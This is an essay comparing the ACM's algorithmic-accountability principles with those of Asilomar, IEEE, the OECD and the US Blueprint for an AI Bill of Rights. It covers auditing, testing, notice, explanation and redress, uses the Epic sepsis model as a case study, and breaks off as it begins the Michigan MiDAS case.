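# The ACM's principles for algorithmic systems compared with those of the IEEE, Asilomar, the OECD and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

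## The documents, their authority and the citations between them

An algorithmic system makes or recommends decisions by computation, whether or not it learns from data. Lenders, employers, hospitals, schools and courts use such systems to help decide who gets credit, a job, treatment or parole. The systems can reproduce bias in the data they use, and sometimes even their owners can't explain a particular result. From the mid-2010s, professional societies, research institutes and governments responded with lists of principles for the people who build and run these systems. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists and computing professionals, issued a list of seven principles in 2017 and a list of nine in 2022.

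Four other documents from those years address many of the same questions: the Asilomar AI Principles, *Ethically Aligned Design* from the engineering society IEEE, the AI Principles of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Their sources range from conference participants to government ministers, so the word "should" has more authority in some of them than in others.

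### Six documents in order of date

The ACM's US Public Policy Council (USACM) published the ACM's first list of principles, the two-page *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), on 12 January 2017. The Council, which has since become the US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC), speaks to the US government on computing matters. According to the ACM's press release, *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), a committee drafts each statement and the full Council approves it. A working group on algorithmic accountability, then about six months old, started this one. The problems mentioned in the release included job sites that might show more well-paid openings to men than to women, and computer-generated reports that might bias sentencing against African Americans. The Council addressed its seven principles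 to owners, designers, builders and users of algorithms, to the institutions that rely on them, and to regulators. Rohde (2018), in *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes*, a comparison for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, records that the ACM's European policy committee signed the same text on 25 May 2017.

The Asilomar principles appeared in the same month as the ACM's. Their publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a think tank that works on extreme large-scale risks from technology. It had brought together people from universities and industry for a conference at Asilomar in California. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. The organisers read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and reduced it to draft principles. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the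 draft, then had small groups rework it on site. This produced several competing versions of some principles, so the organisers polled all the participants on every version. They kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. The figure measures agreement at one meeting, on a list that the organisers had drafted, and is weak evidence of what AI researchers at large think.

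IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, took longer. It released a first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public comment on 13 December 2016, a second in December 2017, and the first edition, the text compared here, in 2019. IEEE published the comments on the second draft unedited in *EADv2 Feedback*. Thousands of experts sent feedback over three years, according to *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI* (2019), a notice in IEEE's magazine, The Institute. The first edition has eight general principles: human rights, well-being, data agency, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. They open a volume of nearly 300 pages, with chapters on subjects ranging from law to emotion-sensing machines. The volume is intended for technologists, educators and policymakers.

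The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first of these documents to come from governments, and the organisation describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and academia. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and OECD staff published its deliberations separately. The committee used the group's work to draft the Recommendation and approved the draft in mid-March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two people in the expert group, counted 42 adopting countries. The Recommendation's five principles for everyone involved with AI resemble the ACM's lists,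 but its five recommendations on national policy and international co-operation do not.

On 4 October 2022, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer announced the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). It followed a year of consultation, which the office documented in *Listening to the American People*. The consultation included six panel discussions, a request for information on biometric technologies that drew 130 responses, two public listening sessions, and meetings with companies and advocacy groups. The Blueprint has five principles and a technical companion with practical steps for each. Most of the other documents set out what builders and operators should do, whereas the office addressed its principles to the people algorithms affect ("You should not face discrimination by algorithms"). The three officials hoped that parents, workers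 and patients would use the principles, as well as project managers and lawmakers.

The ACM's second list followed two weeks later, on 18 October. The ACM (2022) reported that its US and European committees wrote the text together this time and that its Technology Policy Council released it. The 2017 statement has no named authors, but the first footnote of the 2022 one lists 25 people: two lead authors, eight contributors and fifteen who commented or helped in other ways. In *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, lead authors Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) set out nine "instrumental principles" for designers, managers, regulators and the public and private bodies that use algorithms.

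### From seven ACM principles to nine

Baeza-Yates and Matthews did not explain how the new list relates to the old one. The pairings in this table are based on shared wording and subject matter.

| 2022 principle | 2017 counterpart | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legitimacy and competency | None | Added |
| 2. Minimizing harm | 1. Awareness; part of 7. Validation and testing | Merged and renamed |
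| 3. Security and privacy | None | Added |
| 4. Transparency | 5. Data provenance; part of 7. Validation and testing | Merged and renamed |
| 5. Interpretability and explainability | 4. Explanation | Renamed |
| 6. Maintainability | Part of 7. Validation and testing | Largely new |
| 7. Contestability and auditability | 2. Access and redress; 6. Auditability | Merged |
| 8. Accountability and responsibility | 3. Accountability | Kept, with a longer name |
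| 9. Limiting environmental impacts | None | Added |

Some of the 2022 text repeats the 2017 text almost word for word. In 2017 the Council wanted stakeholders to be aware of "possible biases" in the design, implementation and use of analytic systems. In 2022 the phrase became "possible errors and biases", and the sentence moved under the heading of harm. Validation and testing is the only 2017 principle that was split up, and its parts now appear under harm, transparency and maintainability. Privacy appeared in 2017 only as a reason to restrict who may inspect training data, but in 2022 privacy and security together became a new principle.

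### What force the documents have

None of the six documents is legally binding. The two professional societies also issued disclaimers. The ACM noted at the foot of its 2017 press release that USACM's statements represent the Council's views and not necessarily those of the Association. IEEE stated at the front of *Ethically Aligned Design* that the opinions in it belong to its authors and do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official policy. "The ACM principles" and "the IEEE principles" are therefore convenient names for the work of committees within large societies.

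Baeza-Yates and Matthews were equally modest about the 2022 list. They meant its nine principles "to be inspirational in launching discussions", research and new governance methods. They left liability to law and public policy, but asked lawmakers to act, above all by requiring audit trails. Rohde had objected that the 2017 list created neither a duty to comply nor a sanction, while conceding that USACM had no power to create either. The Asilomar organisers claimed even less, offering their principles in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) as material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

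An OECD Recommendation is a stronger instrument. It has no legal force, but the OECD defines it as "a political commitment" and expects the governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. The digital policy committee must also report to the Council on how governments implement the text. *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI site, defends the lack of legal force on the ground that countries differ and need to adapt the principles at their own pace. The post reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles by 2024. A text that so many governments can accept leaves each of them wide room to interpret it.

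The OECD has also revised its text twice. On 8 November 2023 the Council changed the definition of an AI system, mainly to clarify that a system's objectives may be implicit, that its output may be "content" of the kind generative AI produces, and that some systems keep changing after deployment. A broader revision followed on 3 May 2024. Ministers added passages on misinformation and misuse, clarified what information AI actors should disclose, and called for ways to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm. They also expanded the text on traceability, which means keeping records that let others reconstruct a decision, and moved it into the accountability principle. The next report to the Council is due by 2029.

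These dates affect any comparison with the ACM. The OECD Recommendation is three years older than the ACM's 2022 statement, but its current wording is about a year and a half newer. For example, the ACM included a principle on environmental impact in October 2022, and the OECD added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability in May 2024, explaining that the subject had grown in importance since 2019. This sequence does not show that the OECD was following the ACM.

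Despite its grand title, the Blueprint has the most thorough disclaimer of these documents. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It requires no compliance from the public or federal agencies, creates no right enforceable in court, and limits no lawful activity of a government agency. Yet the announcement by Nelson and colleagues described protections "to which everyone in America should be entitled". Any practical weight the document had came from related actions by federal agencies, which the Biden administration announced on the day of its release. The three officials called these commitments "only a down payment".

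That administration left office in January 2025, and the Blueprint and its announcement are now on an archive site under a banner that describes the material as "frozen in time". The next president did not have to repeal the Blueprint, as he would an executive order, because it was a white paper and had never been government policy. But the people who had promised action in its name were gone. In 2026 the Blueprint is a historical document that anyone may still use as a voluntary checklist. AGORA's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still gave the status as "enacted" in April 2026, with a summary in which the Blueprint "requires" testing and "mandates" independent evaluations. Both verbs contradict the Blueprint's disclaimer.

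### Who cites whom

The only direct citation among the Blueprint, the OECD Recommendation and the ACM's two statements is the Blueprint's citation of the OECD. In a passage on earlier work, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy named the OECD's 2019 Recommendation, noted that the United States had adopted it, and called the Blueprint "fully consistent with these principles". The same sentence covers an executive order on the federal government's own use of AI. The office gave no point-by-point comparison there to support the claim of consistency, which is easy to make because the OECD's principles are so general. The citation mainly shows that the office wanted to present the Blueprint as compatible with an existing US commitment.

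None of the Blueprint's 115 endnotes refers to the ACM's or IEEE's principles, or to Asilomar. The endnotes name the ACM only as the publisher of two research papers, one on bias in text classification and one on "model cards", a format for documenting machine-learning models. The appendix lists the ACM's USTPC among the respondents to the office's request for information on biometrics, and IEEE among the participants in its meetings. The office says that some of those meetings served to collect ideas for the Blueprint and others provided "useful general context", but the list does not show which were which.

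The ACM did not cite the Blueprint either. Baeza-Yates and Matthews mention only one set of principles, the ACM's own Code of Ethics. They reused several sentences from the 2017 statement without citing it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *What They Are Saying* (2022) quotes James Hendler, identified as an ACM chair, welcoming the Blueprint on the day of its release. The first footnote of the ACM statement acknowledges his help, so ignorance cannot explain the Blueprint's omission. Timing is the likelier explanation, because two committees on two continents had written the statement together and two weeks would have left them little time to take a new document into account.

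The older texts cite just as little. The only footnote in USACM's 2017 statement cites a report on big data by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The preamble to the OECD's Recommendation acknowledges work in "other international governmental and non-governmental fora" but names none of them. The Asilomar organisers read earlier reports but did not identify them in their account of the drafting. That account came out six days after the ACM's statement and describes a drafting process already complete, so neither group is likely to have worked from the other's published text.

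Ralph Müller-Eiselt of the Bertelsmann Stiftung complained about this pattern in the preface to Rohde's comparison, describing such proposals as "silos" whose drafters learned little from earlier attempts. The presence or absence of citations fits that description but does not prove it, because a two-page policy statement has little room for references and its drafters can borrow an idea without citing its source.

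### Submissions and shared people

USTPC tried to get its principles into government documents. On 19 August 2021 it answered a request for information from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which was preparing a framework for managing AI risk. In the ACM's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), the committee recommended the ACM Code of Ethics, attached the seven principles of 2017 and told NIST that both could be "of foundational benefit". The Blueprint's endnotes cite the NIST framework, so the ACM could conceivably have influenced the Blueprint indirectly, but nothing in the endnote connects the framework with the ACM.

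The second submission went directly to the White House office. In *Comments in Response to RFI*, Matthews (2022) wrote on the committee's behalf on 4 March 2022 about the update of the national plan for AI research, and again attached the 2017 statement. Matthews asked the office to define AI broadly enough to include all automated decision-making, and to rank systems in tiers by their effect on people, with stricter testing and documentation for the higher tiers. Seven months later, the ACM's own 2022 statement included the tiers with nearly the same examples: hiring, housing, credit and the allocation of public resources. Matthews was lead author of the comments and joint lead author of the statement, so the idea clearly passed from one text to the other.

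People also moved between the organisations:

- **Asilomar and IEEE.** Francesca Rossi and Kay Firth-Butterfield signed the Asilomar principles. Both sat on the executive committee of the IEEE initiative, Firth-Butterfield as vice chair.
- **IEEE and the OECD.** Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of the IEEE Standards Association, was a member of the OECD's expert group, and Ali Hessami, vice-chair of an IEEE certification programme for AI ethics, contributed to its subgroups, as the OECD's list of participants shows.
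- **The OECD and the ACM.** Marc Rotenberg belonged to the expert group as head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, and later helped with the ACM's 2022 statement. Jim Kurose, who co-moderated the subgroup on the life cycle of AI systems, was then assistant director for AI at the White House office. By March 2022 Kurose was contributing to USTPC's comments to that same office.
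- **The ACM and the Blueprint's consultation.** Jean Camp and Harry Hochheiser put their names to a response to the biometrics request separate from USTPC's, and both helped with the ACM's 2022 statement.

These overlaps make it very likely that the drafters knew of one another's work, but they do not show who introduced which idea to which group. Rotenberg was one of more than 50 experts at the OECD and one of fifteen helpers at the ACM, and the participant lists do not record what any of them proposed.

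Similarity between two documents is also unreliable evidence that one influenced the other. The Blueprint covers automated systems whether or not they use AI, which USTPC had asked for in March 2022. But the office had already invited the public on 10 November 2021 to help write a bill of rights "for an Automated Society".

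## Auditability, testing and records of data

All six documents include some check on algorithmic systems, but not all include the same kind. For example, a bank that uses software to score loan applicants keeps records if it stores the training data, the version of the model and each applicant's score. Its system is auditable if someone can check a decision afterwards, from those records or by running the software again, and it is audited only when someone does so. Testing, or validation, means trying to find out whether the scores are any good, preferably before the bank uses them to make decisions.

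A bank can keep records of its system's data, open the system to audit, or test it without doing the other two. For example, it can log everything but give nobody access to the logs, or allow audits that nobody carries out. An outsider can also audit software whose maker kept poor records by running test cases and comparing the results.

### The ACM's wording in 2017 and 2022

The 2017 "Auditability" principle is mostly about record-keeping. The ACM wanted models, algorithms, data and decisions "recorded so that they can be audited in cases where harm is suspected", but did not specify who should keep the records or who may audit them. The ACM's US and European policy councils explained in the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, that auditability requires logging, for example to resolve disputes or comply with regulation. They left some questions open, including how to log automated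 decisions.

Under "Data Provenance", another principle from 2017, builders should keep a description of how they collected their training data and explore the biases that the collection may have introduced. Under "Validation and Testing", also from 2017, institutions should validate their models rigorously, document the methods and results, and routinely test for discriminatory harm. The councils' article suggested regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work; tests of rare "corner" cases; and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. The statement encouraged institutions to publish their test results but did not require it.

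Baeza-Yates and Matthews tightened much of this in 2022. They made managers responsible for the records, which must now be good enough for someone to replicate a result as well as audit it. Harm that is only "suspected or alleged" can justify an audit, so a complaint from an affected person is enough. They said developers should make third-party testing easier, for example through an application programming interface (API) that lets an outsider's software send test cases and read the answers, and should remove terms of service that discourage testers from publishing results. For systems with a critical impact on life and well-being, they wanted independent verification and validation to be compulsory.

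The ACM's principle on maintainability also calls for a file of evidence covering a system's whole life: its requirements, design changes, test cases and results, and a log of errors found and fixed. The ACM warned that, without this file, a system may become less suitable without anyone noticing as its inputs change, for example when an operator uses facial recognition on people unlike those in the training data. It also asked lawmakers to require audit trails, and wanted clear rules on where organisations record them and who has access.

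Some of the 2017 text became weaker. Under the old list, builders "should" keep a description of their training data, whereas under the new one developers "are encouraged" to document it. The new documentation covers how developers selected datasets, variables and models, but no longer how the data was collected. The new list also drops the encouragement to publish test results. Baeza-Yates and Matthews asked instead for public auditing strategies that researchers and public interest groups could review and improve. Such a strategy shows how an organisation intends to check its system, but not whether the system passed.

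### The other four sets

| Set | Records | Who may check | Testing before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM 2017 | Data, models, algorithms, decisions | "qualified and authorized individuals" if secrecy is justified | Rigorous validation, no stage specified |
| ACM 2022 | The same, plus changes and an error log | Third parties "in the public interest" | Impact assessment; independent validation of critical systems |
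| Asilomar | None specified | "a competent human authority", for judicial decisions | Safety "verifiably so where applicable and feasible" |
| IEEE, first edition | "traceability" | Certification agencies, with public authorities | Certification |
| OECD, 2024 text | "datasets, processes and decisions" | Nobody specified | One phase of the system's life cycle |
| Blueprint | Regularly updated reports on data, risks and tests | Researchers, journalists, auditors and others | "extensive testing before deployment" |

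The OECD is the vaguest about who does the checking. It wants "AI actors", its term for everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, to ensure traceability so that people can analyse the system's outputs and the actors can give "responses to inquiry". It does not specify who may inquire, so a regulator, a court, a journalist or a rejected applicant could ask, and an AI actor could refuse any of them by arguing that an answer was not "appropriate to the context". In 2024 ministers moved the passage under accountability, which makes the purpose of the records clearer because accountability implies answering to somebody, but they did not specify who that is.

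The Asilomar principles, reprinted next to the ACM's in Clarke's *Principles for AI* (2019), start instead with harm that has already happened. Principle 7 reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Meeting it would require some records, but the Asilomar participants did not specify any. Only principle 8 mentions auditing, and it applies only to judicial decisions, where an autonomous system should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. An early IEEE draft included a requirement very similar to principle 7, that people must always be able to discover the root cause of a harm.

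IEEE went further in its first edition: "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable." This covers every decision by autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS), harmful or not. Creators and operators must also provide evidence that a system is effective and fit for its purpose. An endnote comes closer than anything else in the six documents to proposing a licence. It recommends that competent agencies certify these systems before deployment, as they do for other technical systems, with the participation or control of public authorities.

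"Always discoverable" is a hard requirement to test. IEEE reported that its volume had already inspired fourteen standards projects, including those that led to IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7003. IEEE 7001, published in 2021, replaces the single demand for transparency with graded levels for different groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. An assessor can check whether a system reaches a stated level for a stated group. IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, mainly describes a process in which developers identify the people a system may affect, examine how well the data represents them, evaluate the risk of bias and document the work. An assessor can test whether a developer took those steps more easily than whether the system is fair.

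The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, written by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is the most detailed of the texts. It says that outsiders, including journalists, researchers, auditors, inspectors general and ethics boards, should be able to examine the deployment-ready version of a system in good time. Nobody should be able to revoke that access without "reasonable and verified justification". To guard against staged evaluations, the Blueprint specifies "genuine, unfiltered access to the full system".

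The Blueprint's standards for data are also stricter than the ACM's. Developers should document why each attribute and source is appropriate, and a historical correlation with the outcome is not a sufficient reason. They should track data derived from other models' outputs, which can create feedback loops. They should also closely examine the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. The choice of label mattered a great deal in a case that the office cited.

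### A sepsis model at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records, released a proprietary model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) is a retrospective study of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers compared the scores with the 2,552 stays (7%) in which sepsis occurred and calculated an "area under the curve" of 0.63. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. At a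 threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). NEJM Journal Watch noted that an alert was right only 12% of the time. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group for whom a warning was most useful.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A vendor can therefore validate a model carefully but test it against the wrong outcome.

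A later study also found that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor, as noted in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a warning after that is of little use.

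A hospital that had followed the Blueprint's advice in 2018 would probably have found these faults before any doctor saw an alert. The Blueprint calls for testing a system under the conditions in which it will be used, repeating the tests for each deployment where conditions differ, and comparing the system with the people already doing the job. It also says that "not deploying" the system should be a possible outcome. The comparison with doctors would have been the most revealing, because the model caught few of the cases that doctors had missed.

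The ACM's 2022 principles would also have required an independent test of the sepsis model, because sepsis is a matter of life and well-being. But they do not require each hospital to repeat the test, and the result can depend on the hospital. When Wong and colleagues ran the first version of the model at four health systems, its area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A single test at the system where the model performed best could have cleared it for use at the other three.

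IEEE's proposed certification has the same weakness if the agency tests at only one site. According to a summary by the technical publisher Packt, the first edition also advises creators to design systems so that users can combine performance measurements from separate deployments. This would have helped soon after release, because pooled figures from a few dozen hospitals would have revealed the poor results.

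Under the 2017 ACM list, validation could have revealed the fault before the model was used if each hospital counted as an "institution" and had to validate it, but not if Epic's own validation was enough. The audit provision would have helped late or not at all, because it depends on somebody suspecting harm. Staff would have noticed the false alarms before the missed cases, which produce no alert to question.

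The traceability that the OECD calls for would have left records available to anyone who asked, so it could have exposed the fault after deployment. This is roughly what happened in Michigan, where the scores existed and researchers chose to study them. The Asilomar principles would have helped to explain a known failure, but apart from the heavily qualified line on verifiable safety, nothing in them would help a hospital discover one.

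### What happened to the model

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different algorithm that each hospital can tune on its own patients' data. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that development began in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared.

Wong and colleagues evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, and it beat the first version at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to reach that 60% varied from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

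Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a "silent" trial from March to August 2024, in which the software scored patients in 198,494 encounters and stored the results without showing them to clinicians. The trial is a good example of the testing that the Blueprint recommends. The area under the curve was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers applied. Under the definition used to train the model, the area fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspected sepsis.

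A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether it is judged once per patient or on every prediction. Many researchers judge such models once per patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, although the software makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, Wong and colleagues measured an area under the curve of 0.90 for the second version when they judged it once per hospital visit, but 0.76 when they judged every prediction during the stay. A vendor and a critic could therefore quote different figures for the same model, both of them accurate. The Blueprint's advice on labels covers part of this problem, but none of the six documents specifies which unit an auditor should use.

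The bad result did not force anyone to stop using the first version. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations still ran it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, while 95 used the second. Outside checks of such tools remain uncommon. TechTarget describes a systematic review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, that looked for external validations of Epic's prediction tools published from January 2018 to August 2025. It included 22 studies, covering 34 sites. The drafters dealt separately with redress, meaning what an organisation owes to people whom a faulty system has already harmed.

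### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Companies commonly refuse outside scrutiny because it may reveal trade secrets, expose personal data, or help people game the system. In 2017 the ACM accepted all three reasons as grounds for letting only "qualified and authorized individuals" see training data.

Restricted access to a system can be enough to expose its flaws. *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (Matthews, 2019) describes FST, a New York City program that matched DNA samples to suspects. For years defence experts could not see its source code. The first expert to review it, under a protective order, found poor software quality and undisclosed methods that discarded data that might have helped the defence. In Idaho, people who asked why their Medicaid benefits had dropped were at first told that the answer was a trade secret. Forced disclosures later revealed wrong input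 data, problems in internal testing and basic statistical flaws in the formula.

The word "authorized" is a weakness in the 2017 answer because the Council did not say who gives the authorisation. A vendor with that power could choose a friendly reviewer or nobody. A principle also cannot provide the legal order that FST's critics needed.

Baeza-Yates and Matthews dropped the word in 2022. They still allowed developers to restrict access to "qualified individuals" for the same three reasons, but added that such concerns do not justify "limiting third-party scrutiny" and that developers must still admit their errors and repair them. The advice on terms of service rules out another way of limiting scrutiny. In 2019 Matthews had criticised "DeWitt clauses", with which software vendors try to stop customers from publishing benchmark results without permission.

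The second answer works well for privacy. Wong and colleagues analysed each health system's data separately and pooled only the results, so no patient data moved between sites. The answer also works fairly well for trade secrets. The Michigan researchers measured the model's accuracy from its scores and the patients' outcomes, so Epic did not have to publish its formula. Finding out why a model fails usually requires more information, such as a list of its inputs, which a vendor may keep secret.

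The risk of gaming is harder to address. Nobody has much reason to trick a sepsis model, but a fraudster would want to know a bank's cut-off and could find it through repeated API queries. The bank could limit queries or admit only vetted testers, but vetting would again let it choose its own examiners. Publishing the auditing strategy has a similar drawback, because an operator who knows what auditors will test can prepare for those tests and neglect the rest. Baeza-Yates and Matthews left such trade-offs to professionals who know the field, in consultation with stakeholders.

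The ACM's 2022 position on access is better than its 2017 one but incomplete, because it does not specify who decides which individuals are qualified or what happens if a vendor refuses. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights lists more evaluators and protects their access, but it also requires that access to be consistent with intellectual property law, so a vendor could still cite trade secrets to withhold it.

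The office cited one law that directly addresses the argument. A 2019 Idaho statute requires proof that a pretrial risk assessment, a tool for judging defendants before trial, is free of bias before anyone in the state uses it. The statute also opens the records behind the tool to public inspection and bars parties from using trade secrets to block discovery in a criminal case. However, it covers only pretrial tools, so a vendor of hospital software could still refuse to disclose its records.

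## Explanation, redress and responsibility

People harmed by an algorithmic system can get redress only if they know that a system was involved, understand its decision and have a way to challenge it. Someone must then correct the decision and undo its effects, and an institution must answer for it. The later steps depend on the earlier ones, since an applicant who never learns that software scored her loan application will not ask how it did so. Audit trails matter because they provide evidence for an appeal.

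The table shows which steps each set includes and who has the duty. The IEEE row covers only its principles on transparency and accountability.

| Set | Know | Understand | Challenge | Put right | Answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM 2017 | None | Institutions, "encouraged" | Regulators, by encouraging mechanisms | Regulators, in the same way | Institutions |
| ACM 2022 | None | Managers, "encouraged" | Regulators, by encouraging mechanisms | Regulators, in the same way; deployers plan repairs | Public and private bodies |
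| Asilomar | None | Nobody named; only after harm or in court | None | None | Designers and builders |
| IEEE, first edition | None | Creators and operators | None | None | Creators and operators; lawmakers and courts clarify |
| OECD, 2024 text | AI actors | AI actors, "where feasible and useful" | AI actors, by giving information | None | AI actors, according to their roles |
| Blueprint | Designers, developers, deployers | The same | The same, through human review | The same | No separate rule; the notice names who is responsible |

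### Notice

Neither ACM list includes a duty to tell people that an algorithm was involved. Baeza-Yates and Matthews listed the use of people's data without their knowledge among the causes of opacity, but none of their nine principles requires notice. This is a serious gap, because the ACM's other protections are of little use to someone who doesn't know there is anything to question.

The OECD wants AI actors to make people aware of "their interactions with AI systems", including at work. The phrase suits a chatbot better than back-office software. A claimant who deals only with a clerk may never interact, in the ordinary sense, with the program that scores the claim.

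The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's Blueprint sets a higher standard. It says people should receive notice before or while a system affects them, and again when the system's main functions change. The notice should identify who designed each component and who is using the system. The Blueprint illustrates the need for notice with the case of an older client with disabilities who lost home care paid for by Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The client's lawyer could not work out why until a witness at a court hearing revealed that the state had adopted a new algorithm for deciding eligibility.

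### Explanations and rationalisations

The ACM distinguishes interpretability, which concerns the procedure an algorithm follows, from explainability, which concerns a specific decision. A bank makes its system interpretable if it discloses that the software adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. It explains a decision if it tells an applicant that two missed payments in March put her below the cut-off. The applicant needs the explanation to correct a mistake in her file, while a regulator who suspects that the formula is unfair needs the procedure. The ACM had already asked for both in 2017, under the single word "explanations". The IEEE groups both under transparency without separating them.

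Both ACM lists only encourage explanations, but in 2022 the ACM added that explainability "may be just as important as accuracy", especially in public policy. It also warned against "after-the-fact rationalizations", accounts that do not reflect the evidence or the process behind a decision. Suppose the bank's model rejected the applicant mainly because of her postcode, and a second program then wrote a letter giving her income as the reason. The letter would sound reasonable, and she would spend her appeal disputing the claim about her income instead of the use of her postcode.

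IEEE requires creators and operators to build and run systems that give "an unambiguous rationale" for their decisions. It suggests that domestic robots have a button that makes them explain what they have just done. But a rationale can be unambiguous and still be false, and IEEE's accountability principle has no equivalent of the ACM's warning. The OECD asks for plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful", which leaves the AI actor to decide what is feasible and useful.

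### Challenge and remedy

The ACM's wording gives affected people only an indirect route to redress. Regulators "should encourage the adoption of mechanisms" that let people question outcomes and seek redress, which a regulator could do by publishing a recommendation that every company ignores. Baeza-Yates and Matthews used firmer wording in their notes on trade-offs, writing that transparency "must be paired with" processes through which people can seek meaningful redress. But they did not specify who must set up those processes, how long an answer may take or what counts as redress.

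The OECD's current text gives AI actors a more direct but more limited duty. They should provide information that enables people adversely affected by a system to challenge its output. The principle does not oblige anyone to hear the challenge or change the result.

The Blueprint, which addresses the affected person as "you", says people should be able to opt out of an automated system "where appropriate" and reach someone who can "quickly consider and remedy problems you encounter". What is appropriate depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context, so the right to opt out is limited. Access to a human reviewer is broader and covers failures, errors and appeals.

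The Blueprint's technical companion also says that after a successful appeal, the organisation should apply the new decision to every component of the system, reverse the consequences of the old one and take steps to prevent the same error. None of the other sets of principles describes remedies in this much detail. However, the Blueprint is non-binding, so although it addresses the reader as "you", it gives nobody a claim that a court would enforce.

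### Answering for a decision that nobody can explain

The ACM's strongest provision holds institutions accountable for their algorithms' decisions, even when it is "not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithms reached them. A hospital or bank therefore cannot escape blame by saying that its software is impossible to explain. Without this rule, an institution could reduce its accountability by choosing software that is harder to explain. In 2022 the ACM extended the responsibility to the entire system as deployed, so an organisation cannot defend itself by showing that each part worked. It added that nobody should use transparency to shift responsibility to other parties.

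IEEE took nearly the opposite view, that accountability is "not possible without transparency". The disagreement is partly about the purpose of accountability. IEEE wanted to divide culpability between the creators and operators of a system, which requires knowing what went wrong. It therefore proposed a register showing who is legally responsible for each system, and the system's intended use, training data and algorithms. The ACM's rule is better for the injured person, who can turn to the institution that made the decision without first establishing which supplier was at fault. The institution and its suppliers can settle that afterwards, and IEEE's register would help them do so.

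Asilomar's principle 9, as reprinted by Clarke, describes the "designers and builders of advanced AI systems" as stakeholders in the moral implications of the systems' use and misuse, with "a responsibility and opportunity to shape those implications". It concerns professional conscience and leaves out the organisations that use the systems. Being a stakeholder in an outcome is also much weaker than being answerable for it.

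### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process claims and detect fraud. Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state was short of money after the 2008 recession, and that its auditor had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

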